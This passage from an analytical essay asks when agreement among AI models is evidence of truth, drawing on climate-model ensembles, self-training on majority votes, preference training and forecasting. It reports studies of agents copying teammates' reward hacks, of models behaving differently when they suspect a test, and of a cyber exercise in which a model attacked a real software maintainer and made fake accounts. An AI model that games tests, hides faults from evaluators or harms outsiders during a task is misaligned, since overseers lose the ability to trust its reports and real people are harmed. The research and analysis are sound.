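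Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that common measures of similarity tend to give larger networks higher scores. A network represents each example as a list of numbers, and when these lists are long compared with the number of examples, even unrelated representations get a positive score. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to produce a good match by chance.

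To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples for one network, so that its representation of a dog might be compared with the other's representation of a bridge. Any similarity that remained was accidental, and they used it as the new zero point. After this correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still tended to place the same examples near each other, but not at the same distances.

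Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove the trend, so the overall structures may be converging after all. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that kept their trend operate at a smaller scale than those that lost it, and also compare a different property of the representations. Either difference could explain the result.

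Even complete convergence would not make the models' answers true. Any sensible arrangement of the world's cities would place Sydney near Canberra, for example, but this does not determine which is the capital of Australia. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that networks can converge on accidental correlations in their data, so their similarity does not establish that they represent reality. Similar representations could even cause shared errors, which Kim and colleagues mention as a possible explanation of their findings. The correlated errors that Gorbett and colleagues found inside models are consistent with this explanation.

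The similarity between language and image models is the best evidence for the hypothesis. An image model trained only on pictures could not have picked up writers' habits, so any structure it shares with a language model probably has another source. The shared structure that remains after correction concerns which things resemble each other. It may support a claim that wolves are more like dogs than like bridges, but it offers little support for a claim about a date or a legal ruling.

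### Scaling laws and repeated mistakes

Scaling laws look more like physics. These formulas predict how far a model's average training penalty will fall as developers add data, computing power and adjustable weights. But in pretraining, the penalty measures how well the model predicts text, and a scaling law doesn't show whether that text is true.

Suppose 80 percent of the articles on a subject repeat a mistake and the other 20 percent give the correct answer. A model that assigns probability *q* to the mistake has an average penalty of −0.8 log *q* − 0.2 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* is 0.8. As models become better at predicting these articles, their values of *q* all approach 0.8, so they come to agree on the mistake. Real models can do better because the surrounding text may show whether a source is careful, and post-training can teach them to favour careful sources. The scaling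 law doesn't predict whether either will happen.

### Orbits without Newton's laws

A network might also learn a real law from its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planetary motion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems it had not seen.

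The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton, that force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. A separate program searched for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. For five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of 2.19*m*₁. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible.

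Several networks of this kind could agree almost perfectly about where a planet will be next week. Their agreement would be good evidence of its position, because each has a tested record of predicting positions, but it would be no evidence that they could calculate the force.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models whose training text must have included Newton's law: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet along its orbit and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the rest. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the results were poor. Newer models are much better at mathematics and science and might well pass, but the test still illustrates that a model can fail to apply a law from its training text when the question doesn't name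 that law.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure on orbits to the network's design. The original network divided space into thousands of bins and at first treated neighbouring bins as unrelated, so it never learned an accurate map. Liu and colleagues instead gave their network exact coordinates and added small random errors to the positions during training so it would learn to recover from its own mistakes. Their network predicted orbits well but still didn't use Newton's method.

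What the network learned depended on how many past positions it could use. A network given 100 positions could fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. Liu and colleagues could read the ellipse's dimensions almost perfectly from its internal numbers. A network given only the last two positions had too little information to fit an ellipse. Two positions give the planet's velocity, and the force determines how that velocity changes. Liu and colleagues could read the force from this network's internal numbers with an accuracy of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.9 for the network given 100 positions.

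The network that fitted ellipses predicted the planets' positions more accurately, so a developer who chose the network with the smallest error would have rejected the one that had learned Newton's forces. Ellipses correctly describe the orbit of a single planet around a sun, but they fail when a third body disturbs the orbit, while Newton's law still applies. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a network that had learned the underlying law would work in truly unfamiliar conditions.

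More recent work shows that different networks can learn the same physical law from data. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained six video-generating models on simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training method included no law of motion. A pendulum takes about 7 percent longer to complete a swing when it starts at 60 degrees than when it starts at 10. Five of the six models reproduced this difference after seeing two seconds of motion, although the effect made up less than 1 percent of the squared movement in the training videos. When given only one picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees, four of those five failed to reproduce it, and one of the four left the lamp motionless in the air.

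All those training videos came from the same equation of motion. The researchers knew the equation, so they could check whether the models had learned it. No such equation produces text, and the people who write it vary greatly in what they know.

Other results from 2026 are less encouraging, even for physics. *NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models that handle both images and text, nearly all with openly available weights. The models did reasonably well on common-sense tasks but struggled with Newtonian physics. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) examined models that predict missing entries in tables. These models filled in physical measurements well but showed no sign of using the rule that the units on both sides of a physical equation must match.

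The evidence for a scientific law can support an answer that language models agree on, if the law answers the question and the models apply it. A user can test whether they apply it by changing the question. For example, if three models agree on the gravitational force between two bodies, the user can double the distance and ask again. Each answer should fall to a quarter of its original value. A model whose answer falls only to half is not applying Newton's law, even if its first answer matched the others.

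## Systems trained to agree, copying one another or acting strategically

Scientists tune climate models, for example by adjusting uncertain numbers in the cloud formulas until the results fit observations. A group may also look harder for faults in a model whose results differ from everyone else's, which would bring the models' results closer together. But only the scientists respond to the comparison. Once a simulation starts, the program does the same calculations whether or not the output will go into an IPCC report.

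A language model can respond to being compared or judged. Developers can reward it in training for giving the same answer as most other attempts. In a team, it can read and copy its teammates' answers. It may also behave differently when a task looks like a test. Agreement can be worthless as evidence if it results from this training or from copying, and strategic behaviour can make it evidence for the opposite conclusion.

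### Majority answers as a training reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, but many problems have no answer key. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement among a model's own answers instead. The model answers each question many times, and the training program treats the most frequent final answer as correct. Each attempt scores 1 if it matches that answer and 0 otherwise. The program then makes the matching attempts more probable and moves on to new questions, using the updated model's answers to find each new majority.

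Rewarding a model for giving the same answer as most of its own attempts can work because the majority is often right when a single attempt is not. If the right answer comes up in 20 of 32 attempts, the reward strengthens it and weakens the answers in the other 12. But the scores would be the same if the 20 matching answers were wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that for a single question this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct.

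Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions many times. On 70 of them its most frequent answer is right and makes up 80 percent of its attempts. On the other 30 its most frequent answer is wrong and makes up 50 percent, while the right answer makes up 20 percent. A single attempt is then correct 62 percent of the time, and 80 percent agreement always means that the most frequent answer is right. Now suppose training leads the model to give its most frequent answer every time. Its accuracy rises to 70 percent, but its attempts now agree perfectly on all 100 questions, so a user can no longer use agreement to pick out the 30 wrong answers.

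Shafayat and colleagues trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in this way and tested it on competition problems from outside the training sets. With two of the three training sets, its accuracy roughly doubled, about the same improvement as when they trained it on the correct answers. With the third set, which was harder, accuracy rose for the first 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. A model that gives one answer to everything always agrees with itself, so it receives the highest possible reward.

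*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model trained on science questions. One question was about preparing a sugar solution, and another was about the maximum speed of a wheel. The model correctly derived 68.4 grams for the first and a short formula for the second, but gave "0" as its final answer to both. It received full reward because all its attempts agreed. Anyone who used self-consistency to measure confidence would have trusted these answers more than almost any others.

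Shafayat and colleagues could prevent the collapse by stopping training when accuracy began to fall on a small set of questions with known answers. Training on fixed majority answers from the original model also helped, as did training only on the easiest third of the questions. Other researchers have since built safeguards meant to intervene before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that the reward in these methods still comes from the model's own answers, so it does not independently guarantee that they are correct.

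### Why wrong majorities often do little harm

The example with 100 questions treats each question separately, which makes the method look worse than it is. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, looked at whole batches. Each training step sums the weight changes from many questions. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong majority on one question therefore matters little unless wrong majorities on many questions push the weights in the same direction.

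If 100 changes of equal size point in unrelated directions, their sum is typically about ten times the size of one change, because the sum grows with the square root of the number of changes. If they all point in the same direction, the sum is 100 times the size of one change. Useful changes tend to share a direction, so in a large batch their sum outgrows that of unrelated errors.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct scores. They measured how closely the resulting training step matched the direction that the correct scores would have given, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one. Reversing 20 percent of the scores at random left the figure at about 1. Reversing the same share by a single rule based on answer length cut it to 0.29. Reversing 31 percent by that rule brought the figure slightly below zero, so the model was moving away from the correct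 direction. The errors of majority voting on mathematics problems behaved like the random ones.

Training on other questions can even correct a wrong majority answer. In a run with one small model, the majority answer was wrong on 66 difficult test problems at the start, and after 20 training steps it was right on 13 of them. Training with correct answers still worked better than the majority reward, raising the accuracy of the majority answer on 500 test problems from 74.7 to 84.5 percent, compared with 77.2 percent for the majority reward.

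In the same run, which rewarded agreement, the model became more accurate, but treating its agreement as the probability of being right would have overestimated its accuracy by more than before. Before training, the average share of attempts that matched the majority was 9 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. That gap grew to 15 points in this run and stayed at 9 or 10 points in the run that rewarded correct answers.

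Wilson and colleagues expect the method to fail where errors tend in the same direction, as with widely held misconceptions. Shared training text can already lead different models to the same mistake on such questions, and this reward would make each model repeat it more consistently. The training runs were short and used one small model, so they are weak evidence about the effect on large commercial models.

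### Preference training and repeated answers

Training on people's preferences doesn't explicitly reward agreement, but Ding suggested that it might still concentrate a model's probability on one answer. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, making the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other.

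The clearest comparison uses Tulu 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released in versions from before and after the DPO step. Each version answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by choosing between a right and a wrong answer. The researchers ran each version repeatedly and measured how strongly errors were correlated across runs. The last column shows the result for ten runs, calculated with the standard formula for correlated answers.

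| Tulu 3 version | Accuracy | Error correlation between runs | Independent answers that ten runs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, before DPO | 64.4% | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 8 billion weights, after DPO | 66.7% | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| 70 billion weights, before DPO | 67.9% | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| 70 billion weights, after DPO | 78.1% | 0.75 | 1.3 |

The correlation rose even more for a pair of models from Princeton, from 0.18 before DPO to 0.64 after. The version before DPO was right only 54.3 percent of the time, close to guessing, which could explain some of its low correlation.

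These correlations compare different runs of the same model. If a model gets each question wrong in 30 percent of its runs, its errors have a correlation of 0 between runs, and if it always gets the same 30 percent of questions wrong, the correlation is 1. Both models are right 70 percent of the time, but only the first gives the user anything new on a second attempt. DPO moved the Tulu models towards the second pattern. It also made the larger model considerably more accurate, so a user would be better off with the DPO version of that model, even though they would gain less by asking it again.

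Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.40 between models from four families, against 0.68 between runs of the same model. This comparison does not show that preference training makes models from different companies more alike, because they had only the finished models, not versions from before preference training. Using TruthfulQA may also have raised all the correlations, because its questions target mistakes that the models could have learned from the same text.

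The researchers then simulated prediction markets, in which traders buy shares that pay out if a given answer is correct. The share price serves as the group's estimate. The traders were copies of one small Llama model, each starting with $100. A single copy answering alone was right 70.2 percent of the time, while markets of 5 to 40 copies were right 66 to 70 percent. With an error correlation of 0.70, ten traders provided as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

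The questions had known answers and the traders followed a fixed betting rule, so the result is weak evidence about the accuracy of real markets, where traders can change their tactics. The simulated traders also saw the current price before each bet, so some of their agreement could have come from following one another. However, separate runs of the same model had correlations of 0.59 to 0.65 even without a market.

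### Copying within teams of agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how seeing another system's work affects AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as reading files and running programs. Its 17 experiments used 20,111 agents in total, counting each working session of a model as one agent.

Each agent received a programming problem with several tests of its code. One test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade the agent to bypass the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent made its program pass. Exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score is called reward hacking.

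Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 percent of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file containing each teammate's code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

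Those teams wrote their own records, so an agent that saw a cheat may also have had a problem on which cheating was easy. Other experiments ruled this out by planting a record and changing one feature at a time. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9 to 86 percent for the older gpt-4.1. The starting rate of 44 percent was high partly because the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat.

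Agents often copied a cheat even after it had been rejected. When the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68 percent of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96 percent without that line. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat also cheated. Vaid considers two explanations. The accepted label may act as permission, which is supported by the drop in copying when the label changed. The teammate's code may also show agents how to pass, which is supported by their copying of rejected cheats.

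Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so how the companies rank may depend on the setting.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and Vaid planted in each network one agent that always cheated. In networks where the planted honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat appeared to 30 percent three rounds later. Warnings from the honest agents kept the share to 12 percent. Across all the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem,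 so the habit did not persist. It lasted longer when an agent continued in the same conversation, where 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not.

All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents were also breaking a rule rather than judging whether a claim was true. Still, a manager who learned that all 16 of a team's programs had passed their tests would probably conclude that the programs worked. If two agents each cheat 7 percent of the time when working separately, and their choices are unrelated, both cheat 0.5 percent of the time. If the second instead sees the first agent's accepted cheat and copies it 94 percent of the time, both cheat at least 6.6 percent of the time, about 13 times as often. Looking for duplicated code would not have exposed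 the copying, because in the experiment that checked this, every agent that cheated wrote original code.

### Why contact weakens agreement

Agreement can be weaker evidence when agents see one another's answers, even if every agent is honest and reasons well. Suppose ten agents answer a yes-or-no question in turn. Each sees all the earlier answers and also does its own work, which points to the right answer 70 percent of the time. The first two agents say yes. If the third agent's own work suggests no, it should still say yes, because two results outweigh one. The fourth agent can work this out, so it learns nothing from the third answer and faces the same choice. Every agent after the second therefore says yes, whatever its own work suggests. Economists call this an information cascade.

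The ten answers then have a likelihood ratio of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, the same as the first two answers alone. If ten agents had worked separately and all said yes, the ratio would have been (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. A user who sees only the final answers can't tell these cases apart. To do so, the user would need to see the answers the agents gave before any contact.

Contact between agents can still improve their answer. One agent may point out a mistake in another's reasoning or supply a fact the others lacked. Begin and colleagues also had their agents debate the questions. With nine honest agents and one instructed to argue for the wrong option, debate led to the right answer 74.0 percent of the time, slightly more often than a single agent reached it. With one honest agent and nine arguing for the wrong option, the figure was 44.0 percent, worse than a coin toss. A team that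 has debated a question may deserve more trust than any one of its members, but the number of members who agree adds little further evidence.

### When reports of safety lower confidence

If systems copy one another or are trained to agree, an extra matching answer may add no evidence. Agreement can count against a claim if the systems fail Dethier's condition that each report must favour the truth. A strategic system might fail this condition because it chooses its answers for their effect on the people judging it.

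Suppose a developer asks ten AI systems whether a new system is safe to release. Each says "safe" with probability 0.9 if the new system is safe and 0.95 if it is unsafe, perhaps because the systems being asked favour the release and try harder to reassure people when there is a fault to hide. One report of "safe" has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95, and ten independent reports have a ratio of (0.9/0.95)¹⁰, or about 0.58. If all ten say "safe", a developer who began with even odds should be only 37 percent confident that the new system is safe.

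Independence normally makes agreement stronger evidence, but here it makes matters worse. If the ten systems always gave the same answer, the ratio would stay at 0.95. Oddly, a report of "unsafe" should reassure the developer, because it would be twice as probable if the new system were safe (0.1 against 0.05). Few people would knowingly consult systems like this, but the developer may not know whether they are strategic.

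The table gives the likelihood ratio when every report is "safe", assuming that an honest system reports "safe" with probability 0.9 if the new system is safe and 0.3 if it is not. For a strategic system, the assumed probabilities are 0.9 and 0.95.

| Reports of "safe" | All certainly honest | 10% chance that all are strategic together | 10% chance for each system separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
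| 2 | 9 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 243 | 7.4 | 91 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 5.8 | 8,300 |

If there is a 10 percent chance that the systems are all strategic together, the ratio stays below 10 however many of them the developer consults. Ten honest judges would almost never unanimously approve an unsafe system, so if an unsafe system does win unanimous approval, its judges are almost certainly strategic. Consulting more systems doesn't reduce the 10 percent chance of that. If the chance were 1 percent, the limit would be 100. If each system has its own separate 10 percent chance of being strategic, ten reports remain strong evidence, because it is very unlikely that all ten systems are strategic. The strength of unanimous approval as evidence therefore depends mainly on how likely the systems are to share an aim.

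### How models behave in tests

Developers could try to measure these probabilities on designs they already know to be unsafe, but the results would mislead them if the systems behaved differently in tests. A system that recognised the tests might call 30 percent of unsafe designs safe during testing and 95 percent afterwards. Developers would then use a ratio of 3 for each report when the correct ratio was 0.95.

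Researchers have studied whether models notice when they are being tested, and whether noticing changes what they do. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from investigations of an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that involved retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. It submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people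 or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation, editing the model's notes to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it attacked as often as before when it went back to the task. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when questioned, that an attack would cause harm. The models' agreement about the right answer therefore poorly predicted what they would do.

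The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They read the models' written reasoning to find out why the models made no attempt in the other runs.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
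| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had perfect records. But GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned obstacles, so it might behave worse where an attack was easier. Comparing only their results would have made the two models look equally safe.

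The newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also noticed much more often that they might be in a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs, though when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it recognised it as such a test 45 percent of the time. Models that suspect such a test generally do not attack, so the researchers could not say with confidence whether the newer models had better aims or were better at recognising tests.

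A model's suspicion that its surroundings are simulated could have the opposite effect, because the model may attack if it believes nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its rate of 32 percent may be higher than it would be in a real setting.

These figures depend on what the models wrote down, and a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Anthropic has also looked for signs of this inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results for Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model appeared, judging by its internal state, to treat the situation as a test and to let that shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little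 or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The audit would look too favourable if the model became more careful whenever it suspected a test, but not if it only reworded its reply.

### Shared mistakes and shared aims

Recognizing a test is very different from deceiving the people who run it, and most of the shared error that researchers have measured can be explained without strategic behavior. Fairly small models make the same mistakes on quiz questions and rough estimates, where they would gain nothing from deception.

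The AISI investigation found a bias that could lead several models to affirm the same false claim without any plan to deceive. When asked whether the maintainer was real, all the models tested sometimes gave invalid reasons for their answers. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They think Mythos 5 was probably reasoning towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task, but they call their evidence for this cause indirect.

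Deliberate deception by a whole panel would require much more, because each system would have to know the truth, recognise that this was a question on which to mislead people, and share an aim with the others. There is little evidence of this so far. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage by any of four models, and those models could not reliably tell test runs from real use. AISI also reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way 7 percent of the time, two other Anthropic models did so 3 and 4 percent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised caution about these results because models were becoming better at noticing tests, which makes an absence of sabotage in tests less reassuring.

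AI agents have tried to coordinate at least once. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a run from the AISI exercise in which one agent tried to share resources with other agents taking the same test and left them written instructions. All of them were copies of one model with the same assignment, which is enough to explain their common aim. The episode shows that agents may try to work together across separate runs, but it is not evidence that models from different companies would cooperate to deceive a user.

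Systems with the same aim could all mislead a user with the same false answer to a yes-or-no question without communicating, because such a question has only one false answer. Copies of a single model are more likely to share an aim than models trained separately by different companies, so unanimous approval from copies is closer to the case in the middle column of the safety table, where the ratio stays below 10.

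The subject of the question also matters. No AI system has an obvious reason to mislead anyone about whether Norway withdrew a medicine in the 1970s, so a user who gets three matching answers has more reason to worry about a common source than about strategy. Strategy is more of a concern when a developer asks copies of a model whether the model's successor is safe to release, because the question has only two answers, the copies may share an interest in one of them, and the developer may have no other way to check.

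## Projections whose target keeps moving

An AI system's answer can't change whether Norway withdrew the medicine in the 1970s. But many people ask AI systems about the future, for example whether a bank will fail or how capable next year's models will be. These outcomes may depend on events unlike any in the training text, and sometimes on the forecast itself.

Three things can happen after a forecaster has learned from past data. The state of the system may change, as when carbon dioxide builds up in the air. The laws that relate its parts may change, so that the same causes have different effects. People may respond to the forecast and alter the outcome. The quantity being forecast is a moving target only in the last two cases, where its relation to past data changes.

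The future climate will be in a different state from today's, but its physics will be the same. The state of AI also changes, as developers buy more computing power. But developers can invent training methods that get a better model out of the same computing power, so a formula fitted to older models stops working. A forecast about AI can even affect what it predicts. If someone publishes a forecast that a certain test will stay difficult for years, developers may start working on that test.

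The same goes for societies that use AI. The usual relation between a computing degree and a job may no longer hold once employers use AI to write programs, and students who read a forecast of fewer jobs may choose another subject. Models that have learned the right laws can still agree on the right answer when only the state changes, but if the laws change, models that learned from the same past are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

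### How climate science handles human choices

No physical law determines how much coal people will burn in 2060, so climate scientists make their projections conditional on human choices. The projected warming of 2.8°C for RCP6.0, for example, applies only if greenhouse-gas concentrations follow that pathway.

Other researchers work out the emissions paths. Nappo's *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* describes their main tool, the integrated assessment model, which joins a simplified climate model to a simplified model of the economy. The researchers turn a story about how society might develop into numbers, which the model uses to calculate emissions, usually up to 2100. Some scenarios continue present trends, while others show the cheapest way to reach a target such as limiting warming to 1.5°C.

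Agreement among these scenarios deserves less trust than agreement among the physical models. The IPCC group that assesses them accepts any scenario that covers the main indicators and is consistent with past observations, and doesn't limit how many come from one model. The modellers also have to assume how fast new technologies can spread and whether the public will accept a policy, with few long records to check these assumptions against. Recent analyses disagree, for example, about how quickly carbon dioxide removal could grow. Nappo considers it debatable whether a single scenario is more trustworthy than a forecast by experts.

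Warming affects the economy, and through it emissions, but a physical model needs only the resulting greenhouse gas concentrations to calculate the climate. Climate scientists can therefore keep uncertainty about emissions separate from uncertainty about how the climate responds.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A forecaster could similarly project how capable AI models will be if, say, the number of researchers stays constant. This is harder if AI does some of the research, because each improvement then helps produce the next. Developers take this possibility seriously. OpenAI's safety document for its GPT-6.2 models, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has a section on threats from AI self-improvement.

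A small calculation shows what this does to a conditional projection. Let one unit of progress be what human researchers achieve in a year without help from AI, and let each unit of progress add a fraction *f* of the human effort. If *A* is the progress so far, it grows at a rate of 1 + *fA*, and after *t* years

*A* = (e^(*ft*) − 1)/*f*.

| Effort that each unit of progress adds (*f*) | Progress after 1 year | Progress after 10 years |
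|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 10 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 17 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 32 |
| 30% | 1.17 | 64 |

Human effort is the same in every row, so a scenario that specified only human effort would allow results that differ by a factor of six. After one year the rows differ by at most 17 percent, which a rough measure of progress might not detect. Several forecasting models that left out the feedback could fit the first year well and agree on a figure of 10 for the tenth year, but all be far too low. The calculation ignores the possibility that discoveries become harder to make, which would slow progress and could make the same models' forecasts too high.

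The forecaster can add *f* to the conditions and project what will happen if it is 20 percent. This is legitimate, but nobody knows whether *f* will stay the same from one generation of models to the next. Modelers make a similar choice when they build integrated assessment models, since some take technological development as given and others calculate it from the rest of the model. AI could also redirect research, for instance towards problems whose results a program can check. A scenario that specified only the total research effort would miss this change.

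### Scores that rose within months

The measures of AI progress move too. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar games whose rules and goals they must work out without instructions. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Newer models did no better that spring, with scores of 0.43 and 0.18 percent in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the same setup, according to ARC Prize, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

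If three AI systems had training text ending in May 2026, all three might answer in November, without a web search, that the best models score below 1 percent. They would be wrong, even though each would be correctly reporting what it had learned.

A score also depends on how the testers run the model. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while another, the provider adapter, also preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for both setups at six levels of reasoning effort, ranging from 17.5 to 99.9 percent for the same model. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had already described in July how much such choices mattered for an earlier model. A forecast that GPT-6.2 Astra would score above 90 percent was correct for one setup, where the model scored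 100, and wrong for the other. Several AI systems could agree on that forecast without it being clear which setup it referred to.

The people who built the test were also surprised. A comment on the discussion site Hacker News quotes the creator of ARC-AGI as expecting a leading model to master it "in about a year", depending on how much developers targeted it. It took about six months. This projection was conditional, but on how developers would respond to the test. ARC Prize had also expected AI to need more actions than people, even on games it could solve. With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels.

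ARC Prize extends its tests as models master them, and it is now considering what the next test should measure. Weather stations have recorded much the same quantity since the nineteenth century, so climate scientists can compare a projection with decades of observations. A test that models master within a year gives forecasters a much shorter record.

### Why a successor may not inherit a track record

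A forecaster's record is useful only if the same forecaster is still making the forecasts. ARC Prize's *Results* has entries for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, GPT-6 on 2 September, GPT-6.1 on 29 September and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. If a user had asked GPT-5.6 in July for forecasts about the end of the year, nobody could have scored the answers until after OpenAI had released three newer versions.

A new version can be better at some things and worse at others. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what the user wanted, a weakness that had seemed to be fixed. This is a reviewer's judgement rather than a measurement, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also wrote that the company had more to do to make the new models "nice to work with". Users who had learned to trust earlier versions to interpret vague requests would have had to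 test whether the new one could do the same.

Agreement can become weaker evidence even when every model improves. In the earlier example, two independent models each affirm true claims with probability 0.9 and false ones with probability 0.3, so a claim both affirm has a likelihood ratio of 9. Suppose their successors affirm true claims with probability 0.95 and false ones with probability 0.2, so each is more accurate. If developers trained both successors on much the same material and the two models now always give the same answer, the ratio for a claim both affirm is 0.95/0.2, or 4.75. A user who kept relying on the old figure of 9 would be too confident, and testing each new model's accuracy separately would not reveal the mistake.

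Climate models also get new versions, but the physical laws they share stay the same, and scientists can run each version on the same past climate. Developers can give a new language model the old test questions, but its training text may now include the answers.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

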